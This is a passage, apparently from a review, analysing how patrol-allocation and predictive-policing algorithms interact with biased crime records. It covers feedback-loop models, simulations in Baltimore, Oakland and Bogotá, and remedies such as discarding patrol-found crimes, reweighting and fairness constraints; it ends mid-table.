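Rewarding a patrol for being present at a recorded crime causes a different problem when police discovered the crimes themselves. Imagine two streets, A and B, with equal numbers of drug offences. Past patrols spent 80 percent of their time on A, so 80 of the 100 recorded offences are from there. A new unit earns one point each time it is on the right street when a recorded offence occurs:

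| Time on street A | Expected points from 100 records | Expected points if every offence counted equally |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 50 per 100 offences |
| 80%, like the old patrols | 68 | 50 per 100 offences |
| 100% | 80 | 50 per 100 offences |

The learner goes beyond copying the old patrols and gets its highest score by never visiting B, because an hour on A earns more than an hour on B. The new policy's apparent advantage comes entirely from where police used to patrol. A test on the next year's records would confirm that advantage if the old patrols had produced them. If the new policy was already in use that year, its own patrols would have shaped the records.

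The measure researchers use to judge a policy can favour biased patrols even when the reward contains no crime data. Ghasemi and Ebrahimi's security vehicles earn the same reward for every place they visit. If a police force judged this policy by the amount of recorded crime near its patrols, an even spread of patrols would look wasteful. In Bogotá, a planner who knew about every crime would send patrols to hot spots in Usaquén and probably score worse on reported crime than the model that left those hot spots out.

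The measure can also affect the policy, because researchers often use it to choose which version to keep, as Repasky and colleagues did with response times. If the measure comes from biased records, this choice will favour the versions that best fit the bias.

To find these errors, researchers need information from outside the records, such as a victim survey that records where each crime happened. A cheaper check is to look for areas with unusual records. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) groups areas with similar patterns of recorded crime and checks whether each area's reporting fits that of its group. According to the paper, a mismatch is not an estimate of missing crime. Because the groups also come from crime records, the method could miss an offence that victims rarely report anywhere in a group.

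### What calls for service can support

The makers of forecasting software have a reasonable reply to much of this. Akpinar and colleagues note that Azavea's HunchLab, like its rival PredPol, used reports from victims rather than arrests. These reports, like calls for service, record what people asked the police to do. They don't depend on an officer having been nearby, and for some serious crimes they are fairly complete.

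The reply works best for dispatch, because a dispatcher can only choose among people who have called. Past calls are the right data for estimating where the next call will come from, even if many crimes never lead to one. They are also the right data for deciding where a free unit should wait, if the only aim is to reach callers quickly.

Even then, the number of calls may depend on the service people get. If residents of one area stop calling because nobody comes, a simulator built from past calls will treat the drop in calls as low demand and place units further away. None of the reporting studies above measures the size of this effect, but a police force could look for it by checking whether calls fall in areas where waits have grown.

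For patrols meant to prevent crime, the reply is weaker, because unreported offences matter as much as reported ones. How much weaker depends on the offence. If victims across a city report 70 percent of offences of one type, the records can overstate an area's share of them by a factor of at most 1/0.7, or about 1.4, a limit reached only if every victim in that area reports. At 25 percent, as for most thefts, the factor can reach 4. A higher citywide reporting rate doesn't similarly limit how far the records can understate crime in a single area.

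This favours maps of car theft, robbery and aggravated assault over maps of all crime. Gun violence is also a good candidate, since victims reported 75 percent of crimes involving a firearm to police in 2024, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*. Burglary is reported less often, but its reporting rate varies little between urban, suburban and rural residents. Reporting rates for all crimes together can vary much more within one city, as they do across Bogotá's districts.

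Serious crimes are also rarer, so a map of them has fewer records per cell. Even Southend's violent hot spots averaged only about ten offences each over the whole trial. A planner with 50-metre cells would have to combine several years of data, which would hide recent changes, or use larger cells, which would make locations less precise. Some serious violence happens indoors, where a passing patrol car may do little to deter it.

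Police records are also incomplete for some types of serious violence. Urban victims reported only 13 percent of rapes and sexual assaults to police in 2020–2023, so a map of recorded crime would leave out most of them.

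## Does optimising for recorded crime reinforce itself?

A patrol policy trained once on old records keeps whatever errors those records had. If police keep updating it with new records, it is trained on data that their own patrols helped produce. The errors may then grow, stay the same or shrink, depending on how crimes get into the records and how the program uses those records.

### Two districts and one patrol

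Suppose district A has 10 offences a day and district B has 15. Victims report 40 percent of offences in each. A single patrol works in one district at a time and discovers half of the unreported offences there.

| Where the patrol is | Records from A | Records from B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 + 3 = 7 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 6 + 4.5 = 10.5 |

If the patrol starts in A, the day's records show 7 offences there and 6 in B. A program that sends the patrol wherever the records show more crime will keep it in A, and the next day's records will look the same. Collecting more data in this way will never reveal that B has 50 percent more crime. The patrol would have stayed in B if it had started there.

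The mistake comes from comparing a district that has a patrol with one that doesn't. A learner that occasionally tries the other district avoids this mistake. A day of patrol in B produces 10.5 records, compared with 7 for a day in A, so the learner moves to B.

The patrol gets stuck in A only if victims report few enough offences and the patrol discovers enough of the rest. If victims reported more than half of offences, B would have more recorded crime without a patrol than A has with one, and the patrol would move to B. It would also move if victims still reported 40 percent but the patrol discovered less than a third of the rest.

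Deterrence can also move the patrol out of A. If the patrol prevented more than a seventh of the offences there, A's records would fall below 6 and the program would send the patrol to B. The reductions in the Montevideo and Southend hot spots were larger than that, but those were small places, and one patrol is unlikely to have the same effect on a whole district.

Trying both districts doesn't correct for differences in reporting. Suppose victims report 80 percent of offences in A and only 10 percent in B. A day's patrol in A then produces 9 records, 8 from victims and 1 from the patrol, while a day in B produces 8.25, 1.5 from victims and 6.75 from the patrol. The learner therefore settles on patrolling A, although B has more crime.

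### The urn model

Most police forces divide their patrols between areas instead of sending them all to one. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed the long-run effect of allocating patrols in proportion to each area's recorded crime.

Their model is an urn that holds one ball for every recorded crime, red for area A and black for area B. Each day, an officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and goes to the area of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The first version of the model leaves out victim reports, so every new record comes from a patrol. It also assumes that officers find crime at the true rate wherever they go, which is generous to the police.

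Let p be the share of red balls, and let λA and λB be the chances of finding a crime on a visit to each area. The officer adds a red ball with probability pλA and a black one with probability (1 − p)λB. Of the new records, the share that comes from A is therefore

pλA / (pλA + (1 − p)λB)

If the two areas have equal crime rates, λ cancels out and this share is p. The new records repeat the existing split, whatever it is, so they can't show whether it was right. Chance moves the split early on, when there are few balls and each new one makes a difference, but hardly moves it later.

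The final split then follows a *beta distribution*, which depends only on the numbers of red and black balls at the start. With one ball of each colour, every split from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. With 80 red and 20 black, the final share of red averages 80 percent and has about a two-thirds chance of being within four percentage points of that. So if A starts with four times as many records as B, even though the areas have the same amount of crime, the bias tends to last for ever, but on average it doesn't get worse.

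If the crime rates differ, patrols shift towards the area with the higher rate until, in the limit, it gets all of them. Suppose an officer has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in A and an 11 percent chance in B. When patrols are evenly divided, A supplies 47.6 percent of the new records. When A's share of patrols has fallen to 40 percent, it supplies 37.7 percent. A's share of new records is always below its share of patrols, so its share of patrols keeps falling.

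Patrol shares can take a very long time to approach that limit. In this model, A's count grows roughly as B's count raised to the power 10/11. If both areas start with 100 records, B needs about 200,000 before A's share of patrols falls from a half to a third. No police force would collect that many records from patrols of two areas, so the theorem by itself doesn't show that small differences in crime quickly become large differences in policing.

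The process is faster when the crime rates are further apart or when the program forgets old records. A simulation of drug offences in Oakland by Ensign and colleagues had both features. Each record had a 1 percent chance of disappearing every day. The area with the most past incidents started with 609 records and an estimated 3.69 new offences a day, and the next area started with 379 records and an estimated 2.82. In proportion to offences, the first area should have received 56.7 percent of the patrols, but its share approached 100 percent over 1,000 simulated days.

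If visits don't reduce crime, sending every patrol to the area with the higher rate is the best way to find crime. But the records then suggest that A has no crime, when it has almost as much as B, and B's residents get all the policing for having slightly more. Ensign and colleagues judge the outcome by whether each area's share of police matches its share of crime, which is a reasonable standard of fairness but not the only possible goal for patrol.

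### How much victims' reports help

Victims can report crimes whether or not a patrol is nearby, which limits the runaway. In the two-district example, let the patrol spend a share x of its time in A. A then produces 4 + 3x records a day and B produces 6 + 4.5(1 − x). If patrol time follows the records, x settles where

x = (4 + 3x) / (14.5 − 1.5x)

This gives x = 0.365. A has 40 percent of the crime and gets 36.5 percent of the patrol time, whereas without victims' reports it would eventually get none. The result depends on how much victims report:

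| Offences reported by victims | A's eventual share of patrol time |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 10% | 24% |
| 40% | 37% |
| 70% | 39% |
| All | 40% |

A single patrol got stuck in A in these same districts. Dividing patrol time in proportion to recorded crime brings the split close to the right one, wherever the patrol starts. The rule for turning records into patrols can therefore matter as much as the records, and a program that always patrols the district with the most recorded crime is at greater risk of getting stuck there.

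For Oakland, Ensign and colleagues also ran a version that gave equal weight to victims' reports and patrols' discoveries. Their formula gives the top area about 60 percent of the patrols, which is slightly more than the correct share of 56.7 percent but far less than 100 percent.

The loop's effect depends heavily on the type of offence. With the earlier burglary figures, 41 percent reported and 1 percent discovered, A's share settles at 39.9 percent, so the loop has almost no effect. For drug possession, which nobody reports, A's share goes to zero.

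All of this assumes that victims in both areas report at the same rate. If they report 60 percent of crimes in A and 30 percent in B, allocating patrols by victims' reports alone would send 57 percent of them to A. Adding the crimes that patrols discover lowers that share to 49 percent, closer to the correct 40, because patrols find more where victims report less. Feedback from patrols can therefore partly correct a biased map, although it can also distort an accurate one. A twofold gap in reporting is realistic, since rates in Bogotá's districts ranged from 13 to 33 percent.

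Real forecasting software may be less stable than the urn model. Ensign and colleagues also ran PredPol's published algorithm on the Oakland data, simulating a year 300 times and retraining the algorithm every day on the previous 180 days of records. The split between areas fluctuated widely from run to run and didn't settle at the correct share, even when the data included many victims' reports.

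### Fixed maps, retraining and exploration

A program with a *fixed target map* learns from old records and never updates them. If the map shows 7 offences in A and 6 in B because past patrols worked in A, the program sends patrols to A. The error can't grow, but new patrol findings can't correct it either.

With *periodic retraining*, the police replace or extend the data with new records every month or year and retrain the program. If the program sends the patrol to the top of the list, each new map also shows 7 and 6. The error then looks better supported each time because the new data match it.

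In *online learning with exploration*, the program keeps learning while it directs real patrols, and sometimes sends them to places it doesn't expect to be the best. The learner that tries B and finds 10.5 is an example.

The published reinforcement-learning systems for police mostly use fixed data. In Málaga, Palma-Borda and colleagues used the same map of 2010–2018 crime throughout. Drug-related crimes and thefts were the most common offences in all three zones, so past patrols probably discovered a substantial part of the crime on the map. Repasky and colleagues drew their Atlanta incidents from one fixed distribution, which the units' actions could not change. The Singapore researchers used synthetic incidents.

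Roy and Srivastava's method comes closest to online learning, because it keeps learning from new emergency calls. The feedback loop should be weak, though, because the data come from callers. The planner that uses the last three days of crime isn't a reinforcement-learning system, but it would be more exposed to feedback if its records included offences that patrols had discovered.

Researchers let their learners explore only in the simulator. When a simulated patrol in Málaga tries a new cell, it receives the value that the map gives that cell. Exploration therefore can't reveal errors in the map, though it can find better routes.

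No published study appears to have tested a reinforcement-learning patrol policy over repeated rounds of patrolling, recording and retraining, but the Málaga reward can illustrate what might happen. Suppose two cells have the same amount of crime. In each, victims report 8 offences and regular patrols would discover another 4. If past patrols visited only one cell, the map shows 12 offences there and 8 in the other. Only the 12 is above the threshold for the large bonus, so the new policy will favour the cell that was already patrolled, and its patrols will produce the same counts again.

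Retraining in this case would repeat the error without increasing it. Patrols might still discover crime in the second cell while passing through on their way elsewhere, but two equally dangerous cells could stay on opposite sides of the threshold indefinitely.

### When is it worth looking elsewhere?

Sending patrols to an apparently quiet place takes time that could go to a busier one, and economists have studied when the information gained justifies this. In *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2024) model an inspector who learns about offences only by looking for them. Their examples include building inspections and financial audits, but the reasoning also applies to patrol.

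In the model, an area switches at random between high and low risk, and the inspector can't see which it is. Offences happen only when risk is high. Detecting an offence therefore proves that risk is high, while monitoring for a time without detecting one makes high risk less likely. If the inspector stops monitoring, their estimate of the risk drifts back to the area's long-run average.

Suppose a high-risk area has 10 offences a week, all of which a full-time patrol would stop, and a week of patrol costs as much as 4 offences. Patrolling that week is then worth the cost if the chance that the area is high-risk is above 40 percent. A *myopic* program patrols only when the chance is above 40 percent, without considering what it might learn from patrolling.

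If risk is high half the time, patrolling permanently has a cost of 4 a week, compared with an average of 5 for never patrolling. The myopic program patrols until its estimate of the risk falls to 40 percent after enough quiet time, and then patrols just often enough to keep it there. At 40 percent, the expected cost is 4 with or without a patrol. The program's average cost is therefore 4, the same as patrolling all the time without using the data.

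If risk is high only 30 percent of the time, never patrolling has an average cost of 3 a week. The myopic program eventually stops patrolling and, with no new data coming in, never starts again, so its average cost also ends up at 3 a week.

Che and colleagues prove that this holds generally in their model. In the long run, a myopic program does no better with data than without it. To benefit from the data, a program must sometimes patrol when the week's expected results alone don't justify it, because what it finds will improve later decisions.

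This extra monitoring also deters offenders, but only if they can't see the detection records. If they have the same data as the inspector, they can tell when monitoring is likely and adjust, so all the policies lead to the same loss.

Reinforcement learning can in principle produce a policy that gathers information, because it optimises the sum of future rewards, but only if the simulator contains something for patrols to discover. In Málaga, the cell values are on the map from the start, and in the Atlanta simulation every call reaches the dispatcher wherever the units are. So neither simulation rewarded a policy for checking a quiet area for unrecorded crime. The inspector's cost also omits the effect on the area's residents, who would be policed partly to collect data.

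### Three hundred days in Baltimore

The closest evidence on repeated retraining comes from simulations of crime forecasts. Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol's forecasting method with two hot-spot maps of Baltimore, one based on the last month of records and the other on at least a year. In the simulation, each method assigned officers to neighbourhoods every day for 300 days, starting on 1 January 2019.

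The simulation took its crimes from the city's records. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50 percent chance of detecting each crime there, so two officers would detect 75 percent of crimes and five would detect 97 percent. The simulation added detected crimes, and any that victims had reported, to the data for the next day's assignments.

The researchers tried all eight combinations of 40 or 400 officers, victims reporting 40 percent of crimes or none, and data on all crimes or only aggravated assaults. They ran each combination 20 times.

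PredPol's method usually did best over the whole period. It had the highest average accuracy (the share of crimes that officers detected) in seven of the eight settings. In six settings, it had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in police presence relative to crime. It also spread officers most evenly across individual neighbourhoods in six settings.

The trend over the 300 days was less favourable. The table shows the number of settings, out of eight, in which each measure got worse:

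| Measure | PredPol | One-month map | One-year map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenness between neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in police relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Racial gap in average police share | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 5 | 6 | 3 |

PredPol was the most accurate method in four settings on the first day, but by the last day the one-year map was the most accurate in six. A short trial could therefore favour a method that does worse later.

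PredPol's assignments moved towards Black neighbourhoods when it used only aggravated assaults, and towards White neighbourhoods in most settings when it used all crimes. With assault data, the neighbourhoods that most often got more police than their share of crime were downtown and several Black neighbourhoods, including Sandtown-Winchester. With all crimes, PredPol's list of such neighbourhoods was mostly White, including Mount Vernon and Canton, though Sandtown-Winchester was still on it.

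A shrinking racial gap didn't always mean that the loop had weakened. In every case where the gap shrank, the assignments had started out favouring one group of neighbourhoods and were moving towards the other. Semsar and colleagues point out that this trend could continue past equality and create a gap in the opposite direction. They didn't run the simulation long enough to see whether it did.

All eight settings include the feedback loop. Crime in Baltimore also changed between January and October, and the assignments would have followed those changes even if patrols had no effect on the data. Without a comparison run in which the program received every crime, the table can't show how much of the worsening the loop caused.

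The starting data may also explain why the one-year map was more stable. The researchers assumed that police knew about every recorded crime from before the simulation began. The one-year map included some of this history throughout the simulation, but the one-month map included none of it after the first month. A real police force has no complete history to make its forecasts more stable.

Accuracy and evenness tended to go together, probably largely because of the detection rule. A neighbourhood's first officer detects half of the crimes there and the tenth adds about a tenth of a percentage point, so the rule almost guarantees that crowding officers together is wasteful.

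Semsar and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They treat the city's records as if they were all the crime that happened. They apply the same 40 percent reporting rate to every neighbourhood and every type of crime. In their model, patrols don't deter anyone and officers are equally observant everywhere. Real officers sent to a predicted hot spot may look harder for crime, which would strengthen the loop.

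### Switching the loop off

*A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing* (Chapman, Grylls and colleagues, 2022) did include a comparison without feedback. As Semsar and colleagues describe it, Chapman's team ran PredPol's method for 48 simulated days on three sets of crimes: one spread at random, one mostly even with two hot spots, and one from real records in Kent, England. Police went to the ten regions with the highest forecasts each day, and clearer hot spots formed in all three sets.

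When Chapman and colleagues removed the feedback from the random crimes, no hot spots formed. This is good evidence that the feedback loop created the earlier hot spots, because the crimes had no pattern to find.

They concluded that the bias comes from the model and the theory of crime behind it. Semsar and colleagues disagree, because removing the feedback changed the data but not the model. They also note that if only ten regions can have police, some regions will get more attention than others even when the forecasts are equal. This suggests that the limit may matter as much as the forecasting method. The two-district patrol similarly got stuck because it could be in only one place at a time.

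*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) simulates a system many times under different conditions and measures how unfair it becomes, to find which assumptions matter most. Its policing simulation used the artificial Bogotá crimes and the daily list of 50 hot spots, and added a feedback loop. The simulated police discovered 80 to 100 percent of incidents around the hot spots and 20 to 50 percent elsewhere, and the next forecast used only those discovered incidents.

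The researchers ran 2,304 simulations of 105 combinations of assumptions. To measure unfairness, they took the number of hot spots the program predicted in each district, relative to the correct number, and averaged the differences between districts. Unfairness rose from 0.7 percent at the start to 21.5 percent at the end.

The discovery rate outside the hot spots explained 69 percent of the variation in how much unfairness grew, compared with about 5 percent for the rate inside them. This fits the two-district example, where the patrol got stuck because too few of B's offences were recorded when the patrol was absent. The percentages depend partly on the ranges tested, since She and colleagues varied the outside rate by 30 percentage points and the inside rate by only 20.

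Some of the fairest combinations also discovered fewer incidents, so a police force that judged the program by discoveries might choose a less fair one. She and her colleagues compared their simulation's results with the urn model's, and the two agreed, but they didn't test the simulation against real policing. Both models assume that police discover more crime where they patrol, so their agreement is a useful check on the reasoning but doesn't show how strong the loop is in a real city.

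### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

There is some contrary evidence from real patrols. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days in the Los Angeles trial when officers had the program's map and days when they had an analyst's map.

The study's strengths are that it chose at random which map officers used each day and that it measured real arrests. Each division used both kinds of map, so differences between neighbourhoods can't explain the result. If the program had immediately sent officers to places where they arrested many more Black or Latino people than under the analysts' maps, the study could have detected it.

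Comparing days that used the program's map with days that used the analyst's couldn't test the feedback loop, because crimes that officers discovered on either kind of day could influence later maps from both. Any distortion that built up over the months would affect both sets of maps and largely cancel out in the comparison. Testing the loop would require areas that used different methods for a long time and kept their records separate.

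Semsar and colleagues make the related point that the study didn't look at where police became concentrated after long use of the program. Arrests are also only one result of patrol. Two maps could lead to the same mix of arrests even if one of them sent officers past the same homes every day.

The analysts' maps may also share the program's errors, since both can draw on the same police records. Finding no significant difference doesn't rule out a small one that the study missed.

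According to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, the original trial paper by Mohler and colleagues had several authors with a financial stake in PredPol, which is a further reason to want independent tests.

The choice of crimes also matters, and the Los Angeles maps targeted burglary and car crime. With the burglary figures used earlier, the urn model predicts that the loop would move about a tenth of a percentage point of patrol time between two districts, so even a long trial with separate records would probably find no loop in such data. A trial on drug offences would be a much harder test.

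## What can be changed in the reward, the data or the constraints?

Patrols discover most drug offences and very few burglaries, so the feedback loop is strong in drug records and almost absent from burglary records. The simplest remedy is to exclude from the data any offences that police mostly discover themselves.

### Leaving out what patrols find

PredPol and the makers of HunchLab said they already worked this way. It requires few resources, and in the urn model it removes nearly all of the runaway effect.

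The Baltimore simulation by Semsar and colleagues gives some indirect evidence. When given all recorded crimes instead of only aggravated assaults, PredPol's method and the one-year map detected a smaller share of crime in most settings and spread officers less evenly relative to crime. But the assault data also left out burglaries and thefts, which victims do report, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the remedy.

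Police could instead filter cases by how they began, keeping a resident's complaint about drug dealing but dropping an arrest that started with a patrol. They would need reliable records of who first raised each case.

Both filters stop drug arrests from attracting more patrols, but officers can still make those arrests where a burglary map sends them. Neither corrects for differences in how often victims report crime. The Bogotá forecasts used only victims' reports and still missed about four-fifths of the hot spots in Usaquén.

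### Dividing by the reporting rate

In Bogotá, dividing the forecasts by each district's reporting rate made the number of hot spots predicted per district more accurate, but the corrected forecasts didn't reliably identify the right cells. Akpinar and colleagues point out that correcting individual cells would require separate surveys in hundreds of very small areas.

Even the district reporting rates are imprecise. If Bogotá's 10,000 respondents were spread evenly over its 19 districts, about 526 were in Usaquén, and about 95 of those had been victims. A reporting rate of 13 percent among 95 people has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 6 to 20 percent. Correcting the forecast for unreported crime could therefore mean multiplying it by anything from 5 to 16.

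In a 2024 paper on under-reporting, Jiahui Wu and Vanessa Frias-Martinez estimate reporting rates without a survey. Their neural network has two branches. One estimates the true number of crimes in each census tract from past records and mobile-phone movements. The other estimates the reporting rate, using poverty and unemployment for property crime and a longer list of social statistics for violent crime. Training adjusts both branches so that the product of their outputs matches recorded crime, and the forecast uses only the first branch.

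In reported tests on four American cities, the corrected network's predictions were fairer across racial groups than those of a network with no correction or one with only a fairness penalty, but somewhat less accurate. However, the tests measured accuracy against recorded crime, so even a perfect correction would have lowered the score.

The bigger difficulty is that many combinations of crime count and reporting rate give the same number of recorded crimes. A tract with 4 recorded crimes could have had 20 crimes and a reporting rate of 20 percent, or 8 crimes and a rate of 50 percent. The network can separate the two only because its designers assumed that poverty and unemployment affect reporting. If poverty is also associated with more crime, differences in crime can be wrongly estimated as differences in reporting, or the reverse.

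Reporting rates can also change. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites research in which residents' willingness to report crime depended strongly on whether they saw the police as just and legitimate. A correction based on an old survey could be wrong after a scandal or a change in police tactics.

### Thinning the discoveries

Ensign and colleagues weaken the feedback loop by discarding some of the crimes that patrols discover. In their urn model, p is area A's share of the records, and therefore also the chance that the officer goes there. After the officer finds a crime, the program draws a second ball and adds the new record only if the two balls have different colours. A discovery in A is therefore kept with probability 1 − p, and a discovery in B with probability p. On any day, the chances of a new record are

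from A: p × λA × (1 − p)

from B: (1 − p) × λB × p

where λA and λB are the chances of finding a crime on a visit to each area. Both expressions contain p(1 − p), which cancels out of their ratio. New records therefore come from A and B in the ratio λA to λB, however uneven the patrols are. As new records build up, they outweigh the old ones, and A's share of records and patrols settles at

λA / (λA + λB)

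In the earlier example with chances of 10 and 11 percent, A's share settles at 47.6 percent instead of falling to zero.

In the Oakland simulation, the corrected urn approached the right share for the busiest area, 56.7 percent, instead of 100 percent. When Ensign and colleagues filtered PredPol's input data in the same way, its forecasts were still noisy, but they fluctuated around the right share. Police can use this remedy without access to a vendor's code because it changes only the input.

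The drawback is that the program discards data. Suppose areas A and B have equal crime but start with 80 and 20 records. To bring A's share of patrols down from 80 to 55 percent, 500 new records must be added to the urn. Patrols must discover about 1,070 crimes to supply them, because the program discards more than half.

Weighting avoids this waste by counting each record in inverse proportion to the chance of collecting it, a method from survey statistics called Horvitz–Thompson estimation. Nine discoveries in an area with 90 percent of the patrols count as ten, and so does one discovery in an area with 10 percent. But a second, chance discovery in the less patrolled area would double its estimate.

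The proof assumes that there are two areas with constant crime rates, that officers keep visiting both, and that they are equally good at finding crime in each. For data that include victims' reports, it also assumes that reporting follows the true crime rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction might not work without that last assumption.

Thinning discoveries can even make the patrol allocation worse. In the earlier example, district A has 10 offences a day and B has 15, victims report 60 percent in A and 30 percent in B, and a patrol finds half of the rest. A should get 40 percent of the patrol time. It gets 49 percent when every discovery is included and 53 percent when discoveries are thinned, because thinning removes some of the information patrols provide about B's unreported crime.

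Victims' reports may depend on patrols too. *Surveying Residential Burglaries* (2012) discusses work by Baumer and Lauritsen suggesting that more police activity may make residents more likely to report crimes. Extra patrols could then raise an area's crime count even if the program discarded the crimes officers found themselves.

### Learning from places with few patrols

Neither thinning nor weighting helps with an area that patrols never enter. To explore such areas, police can assign some patrol time at random and record the probabilities. If 10 percent of patrol time is spread evenly over 20 areas, each area gets at least 0.5 percent. An area with only that minimum produces few discoveries, each with a weight of 200, so the estimates are very noisy. Using five larger areas lowers the maximum weight to 50 but makes the map less detailed.

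Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues (2018), in *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*, study how a program can learn to divide officers fairly when it has data only on the crimes they discover. In their main model, each officer catches one offender a day as long as there are enough to catch. If ten officers catch seven offenders, there were exactly seven, but if they catch ten, there may have been ten or more. This is called *censored feedback*, because the recorded count can never exceed the number of officers.

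Elzayn and colleagues measure fairness by the *discovery probability*, the expected share of a district's offenders whom police catch. An allocation is α-fair if no two districts' discovery probabilities differ by more than α. If α is 0.05 and police catch 30 percent of offenders in one district, they must catch between 25 and 35 percent in each of the others. Elzayn and colleagues call this a minimal definition, because it doesn't cover how police treat people who have committed no crime.

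They prove that guaranteeing nearly equal discovery probabilities is impractical without assumptions about how crime varies from day to day. The program would at some point have to send each district at least one officer for every two residents, because a district might have rare days with enormous numbers of crimes that a smaller deployment couldn't measure.

They get round this by assuming that each district's daily crimes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of random events that is fully determined by the average. The program estimates each district's average, finds the best fair allocation of officers for those estimates, sends the officers out, and updates the estimates with the results. If the calculation would leave a district with no officers, the program repeats the previous day's allocation so that it keeps collecting data on every district.

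Elzayn and colleagues tested this on crimes reported in 21 Philadelphia police districts from 2006 to 2016. With 400 officers, keeping all the districts' discovery probabilities within 4 percentage points of each other did not reduce the number of crimes discovered. With 50 officers, a 10-point limit didn't reduce it either, but that limit is loose. Fifty officers can discover at most 50 of the roughly 564 crimes a day, or 9 percent, so one district could still have several times the discovery probability of another.

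In another test, with 500 officers and a 5-point limit, the program settled on an allocation well before the end of a 2,000-day simulation. It underestimated crime by a similar proportion in every district, so it still divided the officers nearly correctly.

Requiring fairness loses few discoveries here because an officer catches someone almost anywhere. Elzayn and colleagues also consider officers who stop people at random. Equal discovery probability then requires dividing officers among districts in proportion to population, regardless of crime. If all the crime happened in one of 21 equally populated districts, this division would find only one twenty-first as much crime as sending every officer there. Real officers fall somewhere between the two models. The Philadelphia test also treats reported crimes as all the crimes and assumes that patrols don't change crime.

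### Penalties and caps on unequal patrol

A planner can also leave the data alone and limit how unequal the patrols become. Mohler, Raje and colleagues (2018), in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*, add a penalty to the training of PredPol's type of forecast. Training maximises

fit to past crime − χ × (sum of squared differences in patrol per resident between racial groups)

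where χ sets the strength of the penalty. They trained the model on Indianapolis crimes from 2012 and tested it on 2013, choosing 50 cells of 300 by 300 metres each day.

Without the penalty, Hispanic residents got 2 to 4 times as much patrol per person as White residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. With it, the groups were close to equal for robbery and car theft. For aggravated assault and burglary, Black and Hispanic residents still got 20 to 35 percent more, because the researchers used the same χ for every type of crime.

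The forecasts without the penalty scored 30 to 250 percent higher on the predictive accuracy index. Some of that advantage may not be real if the records exaggerate crime in minority neighbourhoods. But Mohler and colleagues warn that if those neighbourhoods do have more victims, the penalty takes protection away from them. The penalty cannot distinguish the two cases. Mohler and his co-author Brantingham co-founded PredPol and sat on its board.

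Wheeler (2018), in *New preprint*, argues that correcting biased records would not be enough, because even a perfect count of violent crime would send extra patrols mainly to minority neighbourhoods, where stops would add to existing disparities. His program therefore chooses the hot spots with the most predicted crime, subject to a cap on the expected share of stops that involve minorities. It might choose an area with 28 predicted crimes over one with 30 if minorities are expected to make up 50 percent of those stopped in the first and 90 percent in the second.

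About 90 percent of the people New York police stopped were from minorities, who make up about 70 percent of the city's residents. When the minority share of stops was capped at 80 percent, the 20 chosen hot spots contained only about 55 percent as much crime as the 20 chosen without a cap. Wheeler thinks full equality would usually mean a similar loss of crime coverage, and that a more realistic aim is to avoid making existing disparities worse.

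A cap on the minority share of stops doesn't limit the total number. Police could meet it by stopping more White people, without stopping anyone else less often. A cap on the number of stops per resident would limit the total, but it requires predicting what officers will do when they arrive.

In *An example of soft constraints in linear programming*, Wheeler prefers his fixed limit to Mohler and colleagues' penalty because the strength of a penalty needs tuning. With a limit, the planner at least states the acceptable level of inequality in advance.

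### Minimum visits and constrained learning

The constraints can also set a minimum and a maximum number of visits to each area. A minimum keeps patrols going to areas that the records wrongly show as quiet, and it supplies data for weighting. A maximum stops one area from getting almost all the patrols and limits how much policing its residents experience. Both limit the harm that errors in the target map can do, but they don't correct those errors.

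Palma-Borda and colleagues don't require a minimum amount of patrolling in any cell in Málaga. A minimum for every 50-metre cell would be impossible, since even ten patrols can't reach them all in a shift, but a minimum for larger areas would be feasible. Five patrols have 250 ten-minute steps between them, so giving each of 20 areas two steps would use 40 steps, or 16 percent of the total, plus any extra travel.

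*Constrained* reinforcement learning maximises total reward while keeping other quantities above set minimums. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) uses a learner and a "regulator". The learner produces a policy, and the regulator runs it to estimate each group's average reward. If a group falls below the minimum, the regulator gives that group's reward more weight in the next round of training.

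In a small test on a graph, the best unconstrained policy was to go to a node belonging to one group and stay there, much like the first Málaga patrols. The learner soon met a requirement that every group receive an average reward of at least 0.04. Raising this minimum lowered the total reward until all groups received the same reward.

The result was a mixture of policies, which meets the minimum on average but not necessarily on every run. A police version might give a district enough patrol over a month but none on a particular night. If the group rewards came from recorded crime, errors in the records would also affect the guarantee.

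Repasky and colleagues changed the weight on one area by hand, with puzzling results. A designer could instead constrain each area's response time or lost calls, and training would adjust the weights to meet those constraints.

Fairness constraints still seem rare in patrol systems that use reinforcement learning. Semsar and colleagues' 2026 review describes several reinforcement-learning systems for patrol and dispatch, but only Repasky and colleagues' study examines fairness. *Scaling the Queue* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to complaints to New York's city government, finds a similar gap in research on scheduling inspections and maintenance. General methods exist, such as *AdaFair-MARL* (2025), which enforces fairness constraints when several agents learn together.

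### Four fair ways to divide twelve units

Before setting a constraint, someone has to decide what should be equal. Suppose a city has 12 patrol units and two areas:

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 14,000 | 10,000 |
| Crimes per day | 30 | 10 |
| Size (km²) | 4 | 8 |

Assume that the average drive to a call takes 5 minutes multiplied by the square root of the number of square kilometres per unit. Assume also that each unit checks 100 residents a day at random, so an offender's chance of discovery is the share of residents checked. Each of four reasonable aims then needs a different split:

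| What is equal | Units in A and B | Crimes per unit | Drive (minutes) | Discovery probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of units | 6 and 6 | 5.0 and 1.7 | 4.1 and 5.8 | 4.3% and 6.0% |
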